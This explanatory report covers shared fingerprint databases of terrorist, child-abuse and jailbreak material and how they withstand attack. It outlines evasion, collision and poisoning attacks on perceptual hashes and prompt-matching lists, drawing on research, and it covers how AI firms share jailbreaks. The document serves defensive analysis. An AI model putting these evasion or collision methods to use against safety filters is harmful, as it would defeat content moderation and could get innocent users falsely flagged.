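# Shared fingerprint databases of known jailbreaks and harmful prompts: can they withstand deliberate attack?

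## What is a shared fingerprint database, and how can it be attacked?

A shared fingerprint database is a list that several organisations use to recognise material one of them has already judged harmful. Each entry is a fingerprint, a short value that a program computes from an image or a text, and members compare fingerprints instead of the items themselves. Companies that host images have kept such lists for years, first for child sexual abuse material and later also for terrorist propaganda and intimate pictures posted without consent. With a shared list, companies don't have to rediscover images that another company has already dealt with. They also don't have to send each other the images, which would be a crime for some of this material.

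For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a forbidden image is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should refuse. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that the industry body's member firms had shared jailbreak repositories with one another, under an agreement that also covers other threats and weaknesses. The update does not mention automatic lookup, but turning a shared collection into a shared list of fingerprints would be a small step. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025), by three Microsoft researchers, presents a design for sharing fingerprints between a single company's separate AI services. It turns a suspicious prompt into a string of bits that one service can send to the others.

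Some of the people whose material is in such a database will try to evade it, and others may try to use it against someone else. How much they can do depends on who adds entries and what counts as a match.

### The life of an entry

Suppose a moderator at a video site finds a clip made by a terrorist group. The company takes the clip down under its own rules, computes a fingerprint and submits it to a shared database. One such database belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members are technology companies. The contributor labels the type of content, the group behind it and the behaviour it shows, but shares no user data. The clip must meet the forum's inclusion criteria, which at first covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list and later expanded to include attackers' manifestos and footage they film of their own violence. The operator stores the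 entry and makes it available to every other member. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) reports that the database held about 370,000 distinct items by March 2023, nearly all images and videos.

The other members regularly compare content on their platforms with the list. GIFCT lets each member decide what to do about a match, so the same clip can be removed from one site and stay up on another whose rules allow it, for example in a news report. Members who review a matched item can also record whether they agree that the entry belongs on the list.

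Other databases differ in who can add entries and who can query them. The interface of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) lets members do both. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator, describes the common arrangement as a joint list that many organisations can query but only a few especially trustworthy ones can edit. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023) calls the keeper of the list a "trusted party". Companies have to trust the keeper because they cannot tell what picture a fingerprint came from, and the keeper does not share the picture. If the content is illegal, a match may be reported to the police.

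A person has not necessarily checked every entry. The *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services*, a British regulatory text of June 2026, distinguishes "verified" fingerprints, which come from images that someone had determined to be intimate image abuse by the time of upload, from "unverified" ones. Both kinds exist in practice.

The design by Gill and colleagues works similarly. When one service's defences flag a prompt, software strips out names, account numbers and other personal details, computes a fingerprint from what remains, and broadcasts that fingerprint to the company's other services. Each receiving service fingerprints its own logged prompts in the same way, searches for close matches and responds according to its own policy. It reports back only how many matches it found. The design has no central operator and does not require a person to read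 the prompt before its fingerprint is broadcast.

### Four kinds of fingerprint

The oldest and strictest kind of fingerprint is the cryptographic hash. Changing one character of a text or one pixel of an image changes the whole hash beyond recognition, a property engineers call the avalanche effect. A match is therefore very good evidence of an exact copy, but any alteration breaks the match, including the recompression that many websites apply to every upload.

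A perceptual hash is an image fingerprint that stays nearly the same when the picture looks nearly the same. Ofcom describes a simple version that turns the picture grey, shrinks it, lays a five-by-five grid over it, and records a 1 or a 0 for each square depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average, giving a string of 25 digits. Saving the picture at lower quality leaves most squares on the same side of the average, so most digits stay the same. Large companies' hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash, are more elaborate, but they also measure how a picture looks, not what it shows. They may therefore match two very similar photographs of different hamburgers, but should not match two very different photographs of the same hamburger.

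Texts need a different kind of fingerprint, one based on word overlap. It cuts a text into runs of consecutive words and keeps the set of runs. Stanford NLP's *Near-duplicates and shingling* gives four words as a typical length for a run. Two texts are near-duplicates if their sets are nearly the same, and search engines use this to avoid indexing the same web page many times. Because the method compares only wording, a faithful paraphrase can share almost no runs with its original.

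The last kind, the embedding, is a list of numbers that a model produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. It is the only one of the four designed to capture meaning, which makes it the obvious candidate for jailbreaks, since people often reword them. It is also the hardest to reason about, because what counts as close depends on what the model learned in training. Gill and colleagues turn an embedding into a fingerprint by replacing each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0. In most of their tests, the fingerprint is 768 bits long.

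### When two fingerprints match

Two cryptographic hashes match only if they are identical. The other three kinds of fingerprint match if they are close enough, and the cut-off for "close enough" is the match threshold.

For strings of bits the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Two items match if

H(x, y) ≤ τ,

where x and y are the fingerprints and τ is the threshold. PDQ produces 256 bits, and Meta's specification, as quoted in pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the manual of one implementation, recommends a threshold of 31. So about 12 per cent of the bits may differ. Two random strings of that length would differ in about 128 places.

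For embeddings the usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) ≥ s.

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A match requires a value of at least s, whereas the previous rule required a value of at most τ, so loosening the match means lowering s or raising τ. Word overlap is the number of runs that two texts share divided by the number of distinct runs in both together, and a match also requires a high enough value.

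For example, if the list contains the harmless sentence "the old gardener waters the roses every morning" and someone submits "the old gardener waters the tulips every morning", the cryptographic hashes don't match, and comparing them doesn't reveal that the sentences are related. Word overlap can be measured by comparing pairs of adjacent words. The listed sentence has seven pairs. Changing "roses" to "tulips" removes two of them ("the roses" and "roses every") and adds two new ones, so the sentences share five of nine distinct pairs, an overlap of 5/9, or 0.56.

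A score of 0.56 makes the tulip sentence a match at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.9, the example Stanford NLP mentions. The sentence "the old gardener paints the roses every morning" also differs from the listed sentence in one inner word, keeps five of nine pairs and scores 0.56, although painting roses is different from watering flowers. On this measure, no threshold can catch the tulip sentence without also catching the one about painting. Loosening the rule to catch more variants of a listed item also catches more items that nobody meant to list. An embedding might well separate these two cases, since it does not treat all word changes alike, but it will have trouble with other pairs.

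The overlap also depends on the length of the text. In a text of n words whose pairs are all different, replacing one inner word with a new one leaves an overlap of (n − 3)/(n + 1). This meets a threshold of 0.9 only if the text has about forty words or more, and at a hundred words it is 0.96. Longer runs lower the overlap. With runs of four words, the two versions of the tulip sentence share only two of eight runs, or 0.25. A threshold chosen for long web pages would therefore be a poor guide for short prompts.

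The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Ofcom notes that the right balance depends on the use, and thresholds do vary in practice. *PIXELMOD* (2024), a study of misleading images on Twitter, lists earlier work on WhatsApp that used the same PDQ hash with a threshold of 32 in one project and 40 in another. Gill and colleagues needed a far looser threshold for their bit strings, partly because their system flips some bits at random to protect privacy. In one of their tests, the best threshold was 276 of 768 bits, more than a third.

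A matching threshold can look nearly perfect if someone checks only the matches, because that check leaves out the duplicates it missed. *Dataset Collections* (2026) used perceptual hashing to look for duplicates among medical scans, and people then labelled 5,000 pairs by hand. Of the pairs that the hash flagged as duplicates, 99 per cent were duplicates. About a quarter of the sampled pairs that it did not flag were also duplicates, and most of these were close to the threshold. The researchers sampled the two groups separately, so these shares do not apply to the whole collection.

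As a shared database grows, each new entry gives a harmless item another chance to match something. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, calculate that with N entries and an average probability p of a false match per comparison, a harmless query produces Np false matches on average. If p is one in ten million, a database of ten million entries produces an average of one false match per query. To keep the chance of any false match below 1 per cent at that size, p has to fall to one in a billion. But a stricter limit on false matches also means finding fewer altered copies. When the researchers tightened the limit from one in ten million to one in a hundred million, the share of altered copies found fell from 61.2 to 57.1 per cent for one image fingerprint and from 71.2 to 69.7 per cent for a better one. Those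 losses are modest, but a successful database keeps growing, so its threshold may become too loose within a few years.

Human reviewers can correct some of the false positives, so Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* suggests more review where a company sets its matching to catch as much as possible or relies on unverified entries.

### Evasion, collision and poisoning

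All of these errors occur without anyone trying to cause them. An attacker tries to cause them on purpose.

Evasion means changing a listed item so that it keeps its effect but no longer matches. An attacker might be someone who wants to keep sharing illegal pictures, or to keep using a jailbreak that has recently been blocked. They need the item itself, which they usually have. Being able to compute the fingerprint helps a great deal, because they can then check a change before relying on it. Twenning and colleagues assume that attackers must be able to do this. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues found in *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash* that this is not always necessary, and that ordinary image-editing software can be enough. Human review does not prevent evasion, because an item that fails to match never reaches a reviewer.

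A collision occurs when two items that people would call different have matching fingerprints. This can happen by chance, and Ofcom reproduces two unaltered, unrelated photographs with the same NeuralHash value. Attackers can also create collisions deliberately. A perceptual hash is useful because it gives similar inputs similar values, but this conflicts with the resistance to collisions that a cryptographic hash offers. Attackers' motives are more varied than for evasion. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe attackers who frame an innocent person by getting a harmless-looking picture onto that person's device, or who flood reviewers with false alarms. They also describe a government that manipulates images popular among its critics so that matches reveal who holds them. For an AI service, the equivalent would be a harmless prompt that gets its sender flagged. The attacker needs a way to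 compute fingerprints and at least one fingerprint to target. They can get that target fingerprint from a copy of a listed item, so keeping the list secret does not rule out the attack.

Poisoning attacks the list, or anything a company trains on it. The attacker submits entries or examples meant to make the shared defence block harmless material or miss harmful material. A business could try to get a competitor's lawful material blocked, and a government could add political images to a list meant for another purpose. The simplest version requires no technical skill, only the right to submit entries or influence over someone who has that right. A subtler version, also on Ofcom's list of risks, combines poisoning with collision. The attacker alters an item that belongs in the database so that its fingerprint matches a harmless target, then lets an honest contributor submit it. Anyone who inspects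 the submitted item will find that it belongs there. Where automated defences create the entries, as in the Microsoft design, even an ordinary user has some influence over what goes in, by sending prompts that the defences flag.

An attacker's access therefore matters about as much as their skill. A company that runs the matching on its own servers can hide the fingerprint function and the list, and may notice someone probing them with repeated uploads. If the matching runs on users' devices, anyone able to reverse-engineer the software can get at both. Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac while Apple's scanning system was still only planned. Ofcom cautioned in 2022 that the attacks on image fingerprints had worked in research settings, and that there was little evidence of how well they would work on deployed systems.

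## Which shared databases exist for images and for AI prompts?

Shared lists of image fingerprints have existed long enough to have published rules and yearly statistics. Much less exists for prompts: a private exchange among six AI companies, a public website where people post malicious prompts, and a child-safety programme whose members have started sharing prompts as well as image fingerprints.

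### GIFCT's list of terrorist material

GIFCT admits only companies that have a public policy against terrorist activity, a way of handling user reports and appeals, regular transparency reports and a public commitment to human rights. Members must sign an information-sharing agreement before using the database and follow a code of conduct afterwards. According to its annual report for 2024, GIFCT had 33 members, of which 24 had connected to the database or were connecting to it, including YouTube, Facebook, X, Discord and Dropbox.

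GIFCT does not store the pictures its members fingerprint, so its staff can't check whether a fingerprint belongs in the database. Only the contributor can check until another member finds a matching copy. Other members can then leave feedback, but at the end of 2024 only about 2 per cent of the fingerprints had any.

The company that submitted an entry usually decides whether to remove it. Some companies withdraw a fingerprint once their retention period has ended and they have deleted the original picture. This clears out entries that the contributor can no longer re-examine, but it can also remove a fingerprint while copies of the picture are still circulating.

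According to GIFCT's website, the database accepts cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-256, and perceptual hashes, such as PDQ for images and TMK for video. At the end of 2024 it held about 2.3 million fingerprints of about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and about 200 texts from PDF files. During that year the number of items rose by 38,000, while the number of fingerprints fell slightly because members removed entries they no longer needed.

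That is between five and six fingerprints per item, probably partly because one file can have several types of hash. But GIFCT counts images and videos as distinct only if they look different, so near-identical copies also add fingerprints without adding items, and the figures for single attacks suggest there are many such copies. About 13 per cent of all fingerprints are labelled with a particular attack, and 31 per cent of those, or roughly 90,000, belong to the Christchurch mosque shootings of 2019, which the attacker streamed live. The filmed killing of a man in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for about 120,000. Most likely, people kept uploading new cuts and versions of the same footage, and members kept adding the ones they found. Adding versions like this can help a list keep up with evasion for a while, but the list produces more false matches as it grows.

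Some entries also take more judgement to classify than others. Moderators are more likely to disagree about whether a video glorifies an attack than about whether it shows a killing. Of the fingerprints that have a label for the behaviour shown, three quarters are labelled as glorification of terrorist acts, about a sixth as graphic violence, and only 2 per cent as imminent and credible threats.

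When an attacker films the violence, GIFCT can start a joint procedure in which members quickly fingerprint the footage. It did this four times in 2024. GIFCT used its wider incident framework, which also covers attacks that only require sharing information, seven times in 2024 and, according to its report *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), 14 times in 2025. Seven platforms joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox, Snap and the AI developer Anthropic.

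### The child-protection lists

Specialist organisations often assess reports of child sexual abuse material before companies match against the reported images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit, runs Europe's largest centre for assessing and grading such material. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it assessed 451,210 reports that year and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained abuse material or led to it. It also added 317,101 new images and videos to its hash list. Almost a third of the reports were not confirmed, and without this assessment, the material behind them might have been added to a list.

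Some exchanges in this field share records without waiting for confirmation. INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* describes a network of 57 hotlines in 52 countries that passed on more than 4.7 million records of *suspected* abuse material through a common system during the year. A company that matches against several lists may therefore be using both verified and unverified fingerprints.

Many companies match content against several shared lists. The Tech Coalition is an industry association of 60 companies that work together against child sexual abuse online, and 57 of them answered its survey for 2025. According to its *Annual transparency report 2025*, 22 matched content against the Internet Watch Foundation's list, 18 against a list from the non-profit Thorn and eight against one from Project Arachnid. Eighteen also kept lists of their own. A wrong entry on one of the popular lists would therefore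 reach about 20 companies in this survey alone.

The companies also use different fingerprints. For images, 37 of them used Microsoft's PhotoDNA, 21 used Thorn's hash and 13 used PDQ. Nobody can convert a picture's PhotoDNA value into its PDQ value or the reverse, so someone has to compute the second fingerprint from the picture itself. The Tech Coalition has been doing this for videos with NCMEC, Meta, Google and Thorn. By the end of 2025, the project had fingerprinted more than 784,000 videos from NCMEC's collection, 435,000 of them that year, so that companies with different systems could match against them.

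The same difficulty would be worse for prompts. Two embedding models generally produce lists of numbers that can't be meaningfully compared, and AI companies replace their models often. A shared database of embeddings would need either one agreed model or an operator who keeps the original prompts and recomputes the embeddings when the model changes. The second option would be impossible under GIFCT's arrangement, in which the operator never has the originals.

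AI developers already use fingerprints to check pictures that people upload to their chatbots. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company uses both hash matching and classifiers on its own services, and reported 5,005 items to NCMEC in the second half of 2025. That total does not separate matches with known pictures from new material that a classifier caught.

### Lantern, where companies already share prompts

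The Tech Coalition also runs Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 through which companies send each other "signals" about child abuse, meaning anything that might help another company find the same offender or material. Its *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals for the year. Most were web addresses (574,702) or hashes (369,230), and 6,941 were account information. The remaining 32,729 were categorised as "keywords and generative AI prompts".

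So companies are already sharing harmful prompts, with published numbers. The split of the 32,729 between prompts and single keywords is not public. The tags don't show the split, because all 5,641 signals tagged as AI-related were web addresses, most of them links to services that undress people in photographs. A prompt used to make abuse images is not necessarily a jailbreak, since some image generators comply without any trick. Lantern counts its prompts separately from its hashes, which suggests that members exchange the prompts as text.

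Companies have to apply to join Lantern, and they sign a legal agreement with the other participants. At the end of 2025 it had 31 participating companies, including three financial institutions, and 15 had contributed signals during the year. A contributor must give every signal at least one tag from a common vocabulary. A company that receives a signal must review it, and may act only if it finds a breach of its own rules. Lantern does not support automatic enforcement. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, and companies removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 609 keywords.

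Most participants could hardly have automated the process anyway, since only five companies connected their systems to Lantern through its programming interface. Another 22 relied on a user interface, and four had not finished setting up their access. This is very different from checking every incoming prompt against a list in a fraction of a second. Human review offers some protection against poisoning and collisions, because an investigator has to accept a false signal before it harms anyone. But the Tech Coalition itself warns that signals may stop working as offenders change their methods.

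### The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange

Jailbreaks that matter for weapons or cyberattacks have a separate channel. In March 2025, all member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced AI models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members may share information about weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model and how; and worrying capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons or to act autonomously in dangerous ways.

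Before the agreement, the Forum had tried something more modest. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the people misusing its models, the Forum connected the researchers involved with their counterparts at the other firms.

The six companies in the pilot were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least four of them, or their parent companies, belong to GIFCT, so they have experience with a shared list of fingerprints.

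The agreement limits what a recipient can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security. A company may use a jailbreak it has received to strengthen its defences against known attacks, test its models, generate artificial training examples that close a known gap, or improve the systems that monitor for misuse. Matching live prompts against a shared list would very likely fall within these terms, as would training a classifier on the shared jailbreaks.

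By February 2026, members had shared information of all three kinds, not just jailbreak repositories. The Frontier Model Forum had used this information to produce test data and guidance on prompts in biology and computer security that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The May brief also says that the sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no example that an outsider could check.

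The public statements omit nearly everything needed to judge how well the exchange would withstand an attack. The Forum has not said how many jailbreaks these repositories hold, which firms they came from, whether anyone tests a jailbreak before the others receive it, or how a firm would correct a mistake. The words "repositories" and "artifacts" sound like collections of actual prompts, perhaps with notes on which models they work against. The Forum has not said that members compute common fingerprints from these prompts or compare users' incoming prompts with them, though they may do so privately. On the public evidence, the exchange is a shared collection that each company uses in its own way.

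Later news has not changed this. The Forum said in February that it wanted to bring in other developers of advanced models, but its director's testimony to the US Congress in June still listed the same six member firms (Meserole, 2026). In November the Forum proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks, based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easily someone can use it. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, Ferreira (2026) compares the rating to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft severity scale, developed with the partners in its Glasswing security programme. A severity score would help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, and a shared database could well include it as a label, but it cannot be used to recognise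 a prompt.

In April 2026, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. Members therefore have commercial interests in some of the information shared, so contributors may not always be disinterested.

A stranger would find it hard to plant a false entry directly, because the few contributors all know each other and are bound by contract. The drawback of such a small group is that people outside these companies find jailbreaks too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to the developers.

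### PromptIntel and NOVA

PromptIntel, by contrast, is a public website for collecting malicious prompts. Its creator, Thomas Roccia, modelled it on the way computer security teams exchange "indicators of compromise", such as the hash of a malicious file or the address of a server that attackers use, and search their own networks for them. According to dogesec, a maker of threat-intelligence software, Roccia applied the idea to AI in a post called *The State of Adversarial Prompts* and coined the term "indicators of prompt compromise". His definition, which the security company Anvilogic quotes, covers any pattern in a prompt that points to exploitation, abuse or misuse of a language model. This is broader than jailbreaks because it also includes requests that need no trick, such as asking a model to write a convincing scam message.

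A PromptIntel entry contains the full text of the prompt rather than a fingerprint of it, along with its author, a severity grade, a category and a description of the harm, and sometimes the hashes of related malware. Defenders and everyone else can therefore read the exact prompt.

User ratings are the visible check on the quality of entries, but an entry may have none. dogesec reproduces one record from November 2025, for a prompt that generates malicious code. It had 95 views and no ratings. The record graded the prompt as medium severity, while its attached detection rule graded it as high. An unrated entry may still be accurate, and this one linked to six malware hashes that a specialist could follow up. But other software relies on the ratings. dogesec's converter copies the average rating into a confidence field, so this record would arrive with a confidence of zero. A connector from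 Filigran, which brings PromptIntel entries into a threat-intelligence platform, computes a score from the severity grade and the ratings together. When an entry has so few ratings, a handful of users could change its score substantially.

The detection rules come from NOVA, another of Roccia's projects. A NOVA rule can test a prompt in three ways: by searching for particular words or character patterns, by measuring how close the prompt's meaning is to a short description written by the rule's author, or by asking a language model a question about the prompt. The author sets the threshold for closeness in meaning. The rule's last line defines which combination of results counts as a match.

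A rule of this kind compares a new prompt with what a person wrote about the listed prompt, rather than with the listed prompt itself, so a good rule can catch prompts that share no wording with the original. dogesec's main argument for NOVA is that its rules still work when the wording changes.

Whether a rule catches a reworded prompt depends on its final line, which sets the test results needed for a match. The rule in the malware record requires certain keywords *and* a positive result from either the comparison of meaning or the language model. A rewording without the keywords would escape even if both other tests were positive. The template in the Nova Framework's *Nova Rules Collection* needs only one positive result of any kind, which catches more variants but presumably also flags more innocent prompts. The threshold for similarity of meaning is 0.2 in the malware rule and 0.6 in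 the template. Two rules for the same jailbreak could therefore have quite different error rates, and a user who imports a few hundred rules from different authors has no single match threshold to adjust.

The rules collection is open to contributions and has guidelines for validating and testing new rules, so its checks are more explicit than PromptIntel's ratings. The NOVA software is still young, and users should expect bugs and unfinished features, according to its package page. Filigran's connector creates an exact-text indicator for every prompt imported from PromptIntel, but adds a NOVA indicator only if the entry has a rule. Without a rule, users get only exact-text matching, the kind that breaks most easily.

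The closest thing to a public list of prompt fingerprints may be a dataset of jailbreaks for Vigil, a free tool that scans prompts for jailbreaks and similar attacks. OffSecML, a wiki on machine learning security, links to the dataset, whose name includes that of a common embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Anyone who downloads such a dataset can compare new prompts with old jailbreaks by meaning, but companies do not add their new findings to this one day to day.

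As of early December 2026, no AI companies have publicly described a shared list of prompt fingerprints that they all add to and match against. The Microsoft design would work similarly, but only between one company's services. Practical experience with such lists comes from images.

| Database | Who contributes | Form of an entry | Who checks it | What happens on a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT | Member companies that have signed the sharing agreement | Cryptographic and perceptual hashes, with labels | The contributor; other members can comment later | Each member decides under its own rules |
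| Internet Watch Foundation | The foundation itself, from reports it has assessed | Hashes of images and videos | The foundation, before the entry goes on the list | The company using the list acts, and may report illegal material |
| Lantern | Enrolled companies (15 contributed in 2025) | Web addresses, hashes, account details, keywords and prompts | The contributor, who must add a tag; then each recipient | The recipient reviews it and acts only on a breach of its own rules |
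| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI companies | "Jailbreak repositories" and other material; exact form not public | Not public | No common matching announced; safety and security uses only |
| PromptIntel with NOVA | People who submit prompts and rules | Full text of the prompt, sometimes with a detection rule | Users, through ratings; testing guidelines for rules | Whoever runs the rule decides |

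## Can known images be altered so that they no longer match?

Researchers have altered images to evade every image fingerprint in wide use. The attacker must be able to compute the fingerprint and accept some damage to the picture. Researchers disagree about how much damage and how many attempts this takes, and one team concluded in 2024 that the deployed functions are robust. Most of the disagreement comes from the different conditions under which the teams ran their tests.

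### How PDQ and PhotoDNA read a picture

PDQ converts a picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels, as Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye explain in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022). It then uses the discrete cosine transform to describe the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine detail. PDQ keeps the numbers for 256 of the broadest patterns. Each number above the median becomes a 1, and the others become 0. Saving a photograph at lower quality mostly disturbs the fine detail, so few of the 256 bits change.

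Microsoft has never fully published PhotoDNA's design, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) pieces together an outline from what is known. PhotoDNA turns the picture grey, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it adds up the rises and the falls in brightness separately, both from side to side and from top to bottom. This gives four sums per square, each stored as a number from 0 to 255, for a fingerprint of 144 numbers. Two fingerprints match if the distance between their lists of numbers is below a threshold, but Steinebach knows of no official value for it.

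Both functions always give the same picture the same fingerprint. Someone who has a listed picture and a copy of the function can change the picture, compute the fingerprint again and see how far it has moved from the original. Because these fingerprints change gradually, even a failed attempt can show whether a change is moving the fingerprint away from a match.

Attackers can test altered images on their own copy of the matching software, so the company that runs the matching doesn't see the failed attempts. Meta publishes PDQ's source code. What appears to be a copy of PhotoDNA leaked in 2021, and researchers have extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software.

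### What attackers achieved with plenty of attempts

Jain and colleagues tested PDQ, three simpler functions called pHash, aHash and dHash, and a version of pHash that keeps its numbers instead of rounding them to bits. Their simulated attacker knew the match threshold and could compute unlimited fingerprints, but did not need to know how the function worked. The researchers tried to alter 10,000 images to evade each function at four thresholds. They succeeded every time, except with one image that they could not get past aHash.

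Jain and colleagues measured the typical change per pixel on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. At the loosest thresholds, a change of 0.10 or less was enough to prevent a match for 73 per cent of images with PDQ, 87 per cent with aHash and 95 per cent with dHash. They call changes of this size imperceptible, which seems generous, because 0.10 is about 25 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale and many people would notice that in a clear sky. But the picture stays recognisable, which may be all that someone sharing forbidden pictures needs.

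The obvious countermeasure is a looser threshold, so that the attacker has to distort the image more. Jain and colleagues estimated how many images this would wrongly flag if WhatsApp checked every image people shared, 4.5 billion a day in 2017, against a list of 100,000. With PDQ and a threshold of 30 bits, the system would wrongly flag about 5 million images a day. At 90 bits it would flag 1.6 billion, and the attack would still work. The 5 million figure is probably too high. Four of the five functions gave almost exactly the same number at their strictest setting, which suggests that they were finding real duplicates in a test collection that the researchers had assumed contained none.

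Another countermeasure is to add the altered copies to the database. To test this, researchers attacked 100 images 50 times each, starting from a different random point each time. The 50 versions of an image had fingerprints about as far apart as the match threshold, so listing one version would often not catch the next. Listing altered copies, as GIFCT's members seem to have done with the Christchurch footage, still catches people who pass on those versions, but not someone who makes a new version for each upload.

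They also simulated a rule like the one Apple had planned, which would report a user only after a certain number of matches. Simulated users who sent 100 altered illegal images among 1,000 were about as likely to reach any given number of matches as users who sent none.

*Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to the functions that large companies developed. It used a single general method against pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, with 50 images for each. The attacker knew the inner workings of NeuralHash but only needed to be able to compute fingerprints with the other three. For each function, all 50 altered images no longer matched the originals.

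Zhang and colleagues also tried the reverse, altering an innocent picture until it matched the fingerprint of an unrelated one. This worked for all 50 pairs with pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA, and for 92 to 98 per cent with NeuralHash, depending on how they measured the visible change. Triggering a false PhotoDNA match took about half an hour on an ordinary desktop processor, while an earlier attack took four hours on a graphics card.

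The thresholds in this study were very loose. The researchers compared every pair among 157 different photographs and set each threshold at the smallest distance they found. For PDQ this was 92 bits, about three times the recommended 31. A loose threshold makes escaping harder, so at 31 an attacker could stop much earlier and damage the image less than in this study. But it also makes triggering easier. The altered pictures ended up about 91 bits from their PDQ targets on average, which would not count as a match at 31.

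Zhang and colleagues set no fixed limit on how bad an altered picture could look, and acknowledge putting success and speed ahead of picture quality. PDQ required the most visible changes of the four, as it had for Jain and colleagues.

In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) worked out a full mathematical description of a function that gave the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They used it to make copies that look identical to the original but have very different fingerprints. Their attacks, which also include creating false matches, succeeded in nearly all cases and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. According to the news site CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use. This partly answers Ofcom's 2022 caution that such attacks had worked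 mainly in research settings.

Hash functions are hard to compare across these studies because each team used its own images and settings. A master's thesis from spring 2026 ran the same tests on the same 500 images for six configurations: pHash at 64 and 256 bits, PDQ, NeuralHash and two versions of a newer hash called SmartHash. The simulated attacker knew the function or had a close mathematical approximation of it. At working thresholds, the attack stopped every image from matching in all six configurations, and the altered images kept a high structural similarity to the originals.

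The six did differ in how easily an innocent picture could be altered to produce a false match. The 64-bit pHash was among the most vulnerable. Attacks produced an identical fingerprint for 42.2 per cent of images and came within a tenth of the bits for 99.4 per cent, close enough to count as a match in a threshold-based system. A designer can therefore make false matches harder to create without making evasion any harder.

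### Why one team found the functions robust

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached a very different conclusion about PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. They argued that earlier studies had ignored the limits real attackers face. In their own tests, the attacker could compute at most 5,000 fingerprints per image and had to keep changes to the picture below 0.1 per pixel. An attempt counted as a success only if at least 30 per cent of the fingerprint's bits changed.

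The paper reports several attacks on 100 images. The most successful attack on PDQ and NeuralHash got 1 per cent of the images past PDQ and 28 per cent past NeuralHash. A different attack got 92 per cent past PhotoDNA, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's general conclusion that all three functions are robust.

The disagreement is clearest for PDQ, which all three teams tested:

| | Jain and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
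|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Fingerprints the attacker could compute per image | Up to about 8 million | No tight limit | 5,000 |
| Limit on visible change | None, but kept small | None, but kept small | 0.1 per pixel |
| Bits that had to change, out of 256 | More than 30, 70, 85 or 90 | More than 92 | At least 77 |
| Images that escaped | All | All | At most 1% |

The limit on visible change explains little of the gap. Jain and colleagues got 73 per cent of images past PDQ within the same limit of 0.1, even though they had to change more than 90 bits of the fingerprint instead of 77.

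The number of attempts matters much more. The attack by Jain and colleagues computed 800 fingerprints per step and needed a few hundred steps for most images, so a typical image took hundreds of thousands of computations. Whether a limit of 5,000 is realistic depends on where the attacker computes the fingerprints. Uploading every attempt to a company's server would probably attract attention well before the 5,000th, but an attacker running PDQ's public code at home is limited only by time. Madden and colleagues had slow copies of the functions, which restricted how many images and attempts they could process.

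Attackers are also learning to use fewer attempts. Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, had language models write attack programs and improve them over many generations. On 30 pairs of images, the programs did as well as or better than existing attacks on pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, with far fewer fingerprint computations. They were designed to trigger matches rather than escape them, but escaping is usually easier.

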